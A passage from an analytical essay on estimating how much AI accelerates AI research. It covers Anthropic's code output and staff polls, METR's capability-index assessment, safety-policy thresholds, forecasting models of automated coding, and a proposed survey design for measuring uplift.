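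Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise in output per person, which was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. He concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

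Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, and the count of merged code includes them in full. A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar problem in product development, where their team can now test more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

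Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value, Anthropic's real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold. Under Kwa's simplest formula, that is an uplift of 1.6x. Rush also worries that the average could change because different people are coding, since Anthropic includes anyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months.

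Kwa's models could understate uplift because they count only AI's effect on coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x and Rush's from 1.6x to 1.8x. A reasonable best guess for uplift in the second quarter of 2026 is about 2x or somewhat more, but Rush's numbers are realistic enough that it could be lower.

The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll was 4x, which is higher than the code count suggests. Code output that quarter was 5.8 times its old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4x before any correction for wordiness. To reach 4x, AI would have had to make all the other work about 2.8 times as fast. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic wrote in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgment. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, so the answers should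 have excluded some of the work that only AI makes worthwhile. It still expected the true uplift to be somewhat below 4x.

### Estimates from transcripts

A model can also estimate time savings from transcripts of people's work with AI. In Anthropic's study of 100,000 conversations, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory asked Claude how many hours a competent professional would need for the work in each conversation and how many minutes the user had spent on it. The study found an average saving of about 80%.

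They ran two tests of these estimates. In the first, they reworded the question about the professional and applied each version to 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, so Claude ranked the tasks in much the same order whatever the wording. The correlations would be just as high if one wording had consistently produced times twice as long as another.

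The second test used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, nearly as high as the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only a title and a description and the developers knew the code. On a logarithmic scale, however, Claude's correlation was 0.46 and the developers' was 0.67. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall. If it overestimates the time people would need without AI, it will also overestimate uplift.

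Neither test covered the time people spend with AI, which may be the less reliable half of the comparison. Claude has no data on what users do after the conversation ends. In one group of tasks, people developed teaching materials in 11 minutes. Claude estimated that the same work would take 4.5 hours by hand, which implies a speedup of about 25x. If a teacher then spent an hour correcting the materials, the speedup would be 3.8x. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this problem and note that randomised trials have found smaller time savings, ranging from 56% to below zero.

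The ratio of the two times also may not measure any one person's uplift, because Claude estimates how long a professional would need without AI and how long the actual user took with it. Without AI, an expert user might have worked faster than the imagined professional, and a beginner might have taken three times as long or given up.

Tamkin and McCrory then estimated the effect on the whole US economy if everyone used such tools. A time saving of 80% means a speedup of 5x, and the affected tasks account for roughly 11% of paid work. Their method multiplies the share of work by the logarithm of the speedup, so the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or 17.7%. Spread over ten years, this is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic published. The logarithm allows for people doing more of a task once it takes less time. If they did the same work as before, the gain would be about 10%.

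METR's objection is about substitution within groups of tasks, the same problem as with the easy paragraphs people give a chatbot to translate. The calculation applies the speedup from people's conversations with Claude to all the work in a group such as "writing and maintaining code". If only half the work in each group resembles what people bring to Claude, and AI doesn't help with the rest, the gain is about 9%, not 17%. An AI company that analysed its researchers' transcripts would have the same problem.

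### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Code and transcripts are evidence about the work that goes into new models, while METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the project, interviewing about 15 people at Anthropic and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

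The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a statistical model that places all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

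| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Judging by the index alone, Anthropic might have accelerated only slightly.

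The 1.4x could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues for a real change by pointing out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Based on the public models alone, the rise could have been a single jump at the release of Mythos Preview.

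METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace was 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9x increase is about 0.7x, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. If the overall pace was 1.4x, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3x.

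The 80% depends more on staff opinion than the index does. METR interviewed staff and reviewed employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of acceleration, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment that the full evidence supports an estimate of about 2x, which most but not all of the team reached.

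Another weakness of benchmarks is that models eventually get nearly everything right. METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's. One alternative is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published its record in November and Anthropic followed in December. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code. If AI mainly helped researchers improve that stage, models could get better much faster while loss fell at its usual rate.

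### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

These measurements matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI doing research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

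Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

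METR criticized the phrase "less than two" because "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but also equally consistent with 1.2x. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 lost information in the same way, by offering a single option for every chance below 50%. A company that reports only which side of a threshold it is on hides its distance from that threshold, which is what regulators and forecasters most need to know. In its review of the August report, METR still agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

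Anthropic changed its position within three months. In early November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts. The change from "not yet" to "met" is therefore poor evidence of a sudden acceleration in the autumn, since a small rise from 1.97x, or a forecast of one, would have been enough.

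Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The comparison is not exact. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes some help from AI, so acceleration relative to a time without AI could be higher. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, and if that rate was higher than METR's average, the acceleration that counts under the policy is lower.

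### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's own capability index had risen steadily. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

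One popular measure is the share of a company's research and development that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish this share, which would help in judging how far people still control the work. But as the code share at Google DeepMind illustrates, AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster, so a forecaster should not convert the share into a speedup.

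On 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The remark is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he meant a contribution too recent or too small to affect the trend. The October finding is better evidence because it came with measurements, but it was Google DeepMind's assessment of itself, while METR, an outside group, assessed Anthropic.

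The two companies may really differ. Anthropic's staff might use stronger models, or use them for more of the work that limits progress. The difference could also come from the indexes, which use different benchmarks. If Anthropic's true figure is closer to 1.4x than 1.9x, the gap between the companies is much smaller than their announcements suggest.

### How 12x and 2x can both be true

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that the models the whole company produces were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

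Suppose a project needs 12 days of a researcher's work and then 12 days of computing time. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, her part takes one day, but the project still takes 13 days instead of 24, a speedup of 1.8x. She can start more projects while she waits, but they need computing power too. The extra projects may also be worth less, because the ideas researchers used to skip were presumably less promising. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas.

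The baselines also differ. Staff were probably comparing themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, when staff already had some help from AI. Anthropic's August 2025 survey put that help at 1.5x. A 12x gain over no AI would be an 8x gain over August 2025, so the difference in baselines explains only a small part of the gap.

Timing probably explains more. The 12x figure is for a single month, but METR's estimate covers a year in which AI's help was growing quickly. The median answer was still 4x in March. Models released in the summer depended little on how fast people worked in October.

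So the two figures can both be right, but that only weakly supports 12x, because nobody knows how much uplift it takes to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives about 3.5x. Cotra estimates perhaps 10x, partly because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and notes that this is close to what staff reported. Anthropic's statement in April implied about 40x. These estimates are too far apart for a forecaster to tell from the pace of Anthropic's progress whether its staff are really 4 times as fast or 12.

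## Which answers belong in forecasts of automated AI research

A forecaster has to enter a number in a model of AI progress even if she can't tell whether a company's staff are 4 or 12 times as fast. The input is usually a multiplier on research labour (how much a company's researchers achieve as a group with the computing power they have) or on progress itself, rather than how much faster one person finishes her tasks. The forecaster therefore has to convert a survey answer at least once, and the conversion can change the forecast as much as the wording of the question does.

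### From one person to a company

Averaging staff members' answers doesn't give their company's uplift. Suppose each project passes through four people, who each spend a week on it. AI makes three of them four times as fast and doesn't help the fourth, who reviews the results. The mean survey answer would be 3.25x and the median 4x.

A single project now takes 1.75 weeks instead of four, so it finishes 2.3 times as fast. But if all four people were already busy with a series of projects, the reviewer still gets through only one a week, so the company finishes no more projects than before until some of the others start reviewing too. If they can review equally well and share the work perfectly, the company's output rises to 2.3 times its old level, which is still well below the average answer.

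### What the models multiply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a detailed public model of AI progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made coding uplift the model's most heavily weighted input. Coding uplift here means how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. The group uses it to predict when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

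The simplest version of their method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. The number of months until an Automated Coder arrives is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at arrival − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. These guesses imply that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2028.

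The wait depends less on the starting level of uplift than on the doubling time. Starting from 4x, the figure Anthropic's staff gave in March, shortens the wait from 21 months to 13, and starting from 1.5x lengthens it to 26. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives a wait of 15 months, and a doubling time of eight months gives a wait of 34.

Kokotajlo drew on several sources for the 2x. He treated the 1.04x from METR's follow-up trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considered Anthropic's 4x and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all research labour. The full model uses the current uplift and its growth rate to calculate how quickly AI takes over coding tasks, and from that the capability level at which a company could do without human coders.

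In November the group relied mainly on a measure of progress instead. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a figure from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance. The group then forecast a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

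| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point of capability, if self-reports are accurate | December 2027 |
| The same, if AI automated nothing important a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Steady improvement in AI's choice of experiments | July or September 2027 |
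| Full model, keeping only runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Self-reports gave the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues worry that these reports may be too optimistic about AI. Believing the self-reports also makes the forecast date in the third row later than in the fourth, because if AI was already helping a lot a year ago, its contribution has grown more slowly since. Inflated answers therefore don't always make a forecast too early.

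### From labour to progress

Cotra uses a simpler conversion, which treats an AI model's capabilities as the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If AI speeds up only the discoveries, they have to come more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates that they would have to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is the right range if discoveries normally account for half to two thirds of progress.

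Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour uplift has to be the square of the increase in discoveries. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, and squares it to get 4x to 9x. She then increases this to perhaps 10x to allow for the easy ideas running out sooner.

Forecasters who skip a step can get quite different results from the same labour uplift. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, converts 1.6x in labour into about 1.2x in progress, while Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives 1.3x. They could be counting different things as progress. If research accounts for two thirds of progress and runs 1.3 times as fast, while the other third comes from training compute growing at its usual rate, overall progress is 1.2 times as fast.

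### When respondents confuse the two

The problem of converting labour into progress predates the current surveys. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Five recommended measuring how much AI tools help researchers, instead of only testing what AI agents can do by themselves. The two who expected least from automation recommended this most strongly. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound for their own work. Owen concluded that it was unclear how automating tasks would speed up whole projects, because computing power might run short and extra output on today's important tasks might bring diminishing returns.

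Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" The answers ranged from 1.05–1.1x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. The forecasters concluded from other answers that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between labour and overall progress, so they thought the estimates were probably too high.

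Their scenario reduced the figure for December 2024 from 1.2x to 1.05x, partly because the baselines differed. The survey compared having current AI with having no AI newer than 2022, while the scenario's baseline allowed AI from 2023. The authors also gave weight to their own views. Another forecaster objected that such a large correction, especially one made after seeing the answers, could hide a real signal. The authors said they would have corrected less if respondents had explained how they got from labour to progress.

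Confusing labour uplift with the progress multiplier did little harm while uplift was small. A researcher with a labour uplift of 1.2x might have reported that figure instead of a progress multiplier of 1.1x. With a labour uplift of 12x, the same mistake could mean reporting 12x when the progress multiplier is 3.5x or less.

Describing the pace of progress in concrete terms can make the mistake less likely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The survey asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The question defined this as seeing as much improvement every year as in the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, which is hard to confuse with finishing one's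 own tasks three times as fast.

### An illustration with two unknowns

Suppose progress equals labour uplift raised to the power a, with computing power held fixed. A low value of a means that bottlenecks keep most of the extra labour from adding to progress. The table uses made-up values of a to show how much a affects progress.

| Labour uplift | Progress if a is 0.5 | Progress if a is 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
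| 2x | 1.41x | 1.20x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 1.33x |
| 3.6x | 1.90x | 1.40x |
| 12x | 3.46x | 1.91x |

METR estimated a pace of 1.9x at Anthropic, where staff reported an uplift of 12x. Both figures are right if a is 0.26. If a is 0.5, the true uplift is 3.6x and staff overstated it more than threefold. The data therefore don't show whether staff reported their uplift accurately but were held back by bottlenecks, or were enthusiastic and greatly overestimated their speed.

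The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If true labour uplift doubles, progress rises from 1.9x to 2.3x when a is 0.26, and to 2.7x when a is 0.5. A forecaster who accepts 12x as the true labour uplift must therefore also assume tighter bottlenecks (a = 0.26), and should expect a smaller gain from the next doubling.

The calculation needs two corrections, one for the baseline and one for causes besides AI. If staff already had an average uplift of 1.25x during the earlier period, the 3.6x is only the improvement since then, and uplift relative to having no AI is 4.5x. If AI accounts for only 1.7x of the 1.9x acceleration, the improvement in labour uplift is only 2.9x. The two corrections happen to cancel in this example, since 2.9 × 1.25 is again 3.6x.

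Uncertainty about the pace itself is much larger than either correction. If a is still 0.5 and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, METR's 1.4x estimate, which includes all developers, implies a 2.2x uplift over no AI. The top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8x, implies a 7.4x uplift.

Evidence from two dates could separate overstatement from bottlenecks, but only if staff overstate by the same factor each time. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with AI making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. Staff answers rose from 4x in March to 12x in October. If staff overstated equally both times, uplift tripled while the speed of progress rose by a factor of 1.42. The exponent a would then be 0.32, and October's uplift would be 5.3x relative to the earlier period. But if the May figure were 1.3x, a would fall to 0.24 and October's uplift would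 rise to 8.8x. Nobody knows the May figure that precisely, and the dates and polls don't match well either.

Evidence about bottlenecks would help more than another poll. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is only weak evidence against very low values of a, because a company can keep accelerating despite tight bottlenecks if its labour uplift grows fast enough.

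### Comparing the answers as inputs

Speed answers are most useful as a likely upper limit on labour uplift because they count low-value extra work in full. A forecast that uses them directly as labour uplift will probably be too high.

Answers about value are the closest to the input that the forecasting models use. METR describes its value measure as an approximation to "a multiplier on employee contribution to AI R&D progress", but says respondents find it harder to think about than speed. METR also says it doesn't know how to get from individual answers to the effect on progress. It suggests that the geometric mean may be the right summary if people's errors are multiplicative, meaning that they tend to be off by some factor rather than a fixed amount.

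METR's definition of value could also be narrower. At an AI company, the work that a team or its leadership finds valuable includes customer support tools, product design and security, which may do little to improve the next model. For a forecast of AI research, the relevant measure is the work's value for future models. An engineer whose product work has become three times as valuable may have contributed nothing to those models.

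An indifference question is at most a weak check when put to an ordinary employee, because the money she would accept to give up AI tools depends on how much of the loss she bears. It can expose a contradiction, for example when someone reports a 10x gain in her own work but would not give up a day's pay to keep the tools. A research director's answer in extra staff time or computing power is more useful because forecasters can put it directly into a model.

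Timed results can calibrate the other answers for narrow tasks but are a poor direct input to forecasts, partly because of which tasks people submit. METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 trials probably fell between those developers would have done before AI and those they would choose to do with it. The results are therefore hard to classify as uplift on either set of tasks. Trials with a no-AI group also become more expensive as AI improves, because participants have to be paid for the extra hours they spend working without it.

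Kwa calculates labour uplift from merged code, without asking staff how much AI helped them. A forecaster can use this estimate alongside value answers, since inflated self-reports and wordy code are separate sources of error.

### METR's advice

For companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research, METR's main recommendations are to define the quantity carefully, preferably as value instead of speed, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity before asking individual contributors.

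Both recommendations address real problems. In the four-person example, three people would truthfully report 4x, and only someone who watched the whole project would notice that it depended on the reviewer. Managers also have some practice comparing what new staff, AI tools and longer deadlines achieve.

The case for managers is still mostly theoretical, because nobody has shown that their estimates are more accurate. They may know less than their staff about how much checking an agent's work needs. A company also has fewer managers than staff, which makes it harder to follow METR's advice to use a large enough sample. If about two thirds of answers fall within a factor of two of the geometric mean, the margin of error is about 35% for 20 managers, compared with 13% for 130 staff. A company could ask both groups and compare their answers. If managers consistently gave lower answers, the difference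 might show how much of the individual gain was being lost to bottlenecks.

### Using trends

A forecaster can also ignore the level of the answers and use only their growth. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate coding uplift, but that the trend is still informative unless the bias has been growing. They compared a median of 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users in September 2025 with the 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date.

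A doubling time of 3.5 months, starting from 4x in March, predicts 13x by October, close to the 12x that staff reported. Kokotajlo's more cautious doubling time of five months predicts 9x. So the earlier polls predicted later polls well, but not necessarily real uplift, since staff could have exaggerated in all of them.

The growth rate also depends on which polls a forecaster compares. Todd calculated that the rise from 2.5x with Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview implied growth of about 16x a year. The two polls had 16 and 130 respondents and were only two months apart. From March to October, the answers tripled, a rate of 6.6x a year.

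Asking the same question each time avoids changes in wording, but a constant bias can still distort the trend. METR's respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. The gain over 1x grew from 0.3 to 1, which gives a doubling time of 6.9 months.

Suppose respondents reported twice their true gain above 1x each time. Their real uplifts were then 1.15x and 1.5x, and the doubling time is still 6.9 months. But if they reported 1.25 times their true uplift, the real uplifts were 1.04x and 1.6x. The gain then grew from 0.04 to 0.6, and the doubling time falls to 3.1 months. With a target of 20x, the simple formula gives a wait of 29 months from March 2026 for the uncorrected answers, but correcting for this exaggeration shortens the wait to 15 months.

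These respondents mostly don't work at AI companies, so neither date is a forecast. But the example shows that a forecaster has to decide what kind of bias is constant before relying on the trend. Extrapolating only from periods when uplift was well above 1x would also help, because dividing by a tiny early gain makes growth look enormous.

### Leaving self-reports out

Some forecasters would rather not use self-reports at all. METR judged one of Anthropic's staff surveys to be little evidence about risk. Measuring model progress instead avoids several difficulties, because the measure includes the effects of changes in how a company is organised and of research that AI does by itself, and forecasters don't have to choose an exponent to convert labour into progress. In November, such a measure changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts far more than any poll had.

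There is little direct evidence that self-reports exaggerate gains. METR notes that surveys usually show larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Improvements in AI may therefore explain some of the gap. METR knows of only one study that compared reported and measured gains for the same people on the same quantity, its own 2025 trial with 16 developers.

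It is also hard to leave out self-reports completely. METR relied partly on staff opinion to decide how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, so a forecaster who uses the 1.7x figure also relies on that opinion. Measures of progress also need months of data, whereas a poll can cover the previous week. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October and published in early November, so even a fast assessment mostly describes models that researchers built earlier.

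Forecasters who discounted polls in the spring of 2026 seem to have been right about the level of uplift, but the polls were a better guide to how quickly it was growing. Todd and Greenblatt both thought Anthropic's 4x was far too high and that labour uplift was about 1.6x, which Todd converted to progress of about 1.2x. The AI Futures Project later used the same progress figure for May. By November its estimate was 1.7x, a much faster rise than was likely under its August model.

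### A survey design

A company could collect much better answers by running a short survey every three months. It should invite a random sample of research staff and managers, publish the response rate, and withhold respondents' names from their managers. The invitation could say "We want to learn how AI affects research here", but it should not mention a safety threshold, last quarter's result or the answer the company hopes for.

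Every question needs a stated baseline. One baseline should be no AI at all, with the same colleagues and computing power and enough notice to plan the work differently. Another should be a named model from a year earlier, which people still remember using. All answers should be open numbers instead of bands. The core questions could be:

1. Without AI, how many months would you have needed to do as much to improve our future models as you did last month?
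2. How many hours did your last finished task take, and how many would it have taken without AI?
3. For managers: without AI, how many months would your group have needed to reach last quarter's results?
4. If nobody here had used AI over the past year, how many months would we have needed to improve our models as much as we did?

Asking about a person, a group and the company in turn makes it harder for respondents to confuse labour with progress. They should also explain in a sentence or two why their answers to the first and last questions differ. The company should keep all the answers, including those with poor explanations, and report separately how the results change without the confused ones.

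To measure framing effects, the company should give a random half of respondents a different version of the first question. Cotra's description of uplift as a time warp would work well: if you had no AI but could fit extra working days into each calendar day, how many would you need to achieve as much? The company should also randomize the order of the questions and any numbers used as examples. It should keep at least one version the same in every survey so that forecasters can follow the trend in its answers.

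The sample has to be large enough to detect such effects. If answers are spread as widely as before, splitting 130 people into two equal groups would reveal a difference between wordings of about 27% or more. With 16 people, even a twofold difference could easily be due to chance.

The last part is a timed test on a random subsample of perhaps 30 respondents, modelled on METR's fixed-task pilot. Everyone would practise with the newest model and last year's, estimate the difference in speed, and then do the timed task with one of the two. Thirty people working eight hours each would take 240 staff hours, which is little for a large AI company. Using several different tasks would make the result depend less on any one of them.

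Before sending out the survey, the company should write down how it will convert labour into progress and what corrections it will make. If people overestimate the newer model's speedup by half in the timed test, the company has reason to reduce their answers about last year's model on similar tasks. The test doesn't show how much to reduce their answers about working without AI or about the value of a month's research. For those answers, the company should publish the uncorrected figures, a range of plausible corrections and the anonymous individual answers, so that forecasters can apply their own corrections.
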